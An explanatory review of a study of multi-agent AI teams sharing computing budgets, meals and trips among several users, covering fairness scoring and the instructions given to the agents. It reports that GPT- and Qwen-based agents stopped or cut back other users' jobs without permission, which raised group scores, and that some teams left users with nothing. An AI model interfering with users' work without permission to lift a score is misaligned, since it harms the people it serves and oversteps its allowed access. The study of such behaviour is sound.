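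An agent can achieve a perfect group score and still leave somebody with nothing. In one scenario, four code changes need 130 minutes of testing in total, but the deadline is 105 minutes away. The best plan completes three and drops the fourth, so its owner gets nothing.

Paliskara and colleagues report how evenly users fared only for the ten computing-budget scenarios with four users. They use an index that is 1 when all four do equally well and 0.25 when only one gets anything. The index can't show whether somebody was neglected, because a value of 0.75 could mean that three users got everything they wanted and the fourth got nothing, or that two got everything and the other two got about 27% each.

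The meal and trip scenarios score only one user's request, so an order can score well and still serve the others badly. Teams of Opus 5 agents left somebody out entirely in 13% of the orders and bookings they completed, and teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so in 28%. These figures cover only teams, so they don't show whether a single agent neglects fewer people.

Some teams raised the total at individual users' expense. When allocating the computing budget, agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores than runs of the same scenario without it. Opus 5 agents never interfered this way.

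The instructions also complicate the comparison between single agents and teams with a leader. The researchers told every leader in the computing-budget scenarios to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares. They also told the most successful leaders that giving someone nothing was "a normal, defensible outcome". These leaders' teams beat the single agent when there were four or eight users. But the researchers told the single agent to do its best for everyone, and the scoring counted it as a loss if the agent set aside part of the budget so that each user got something.
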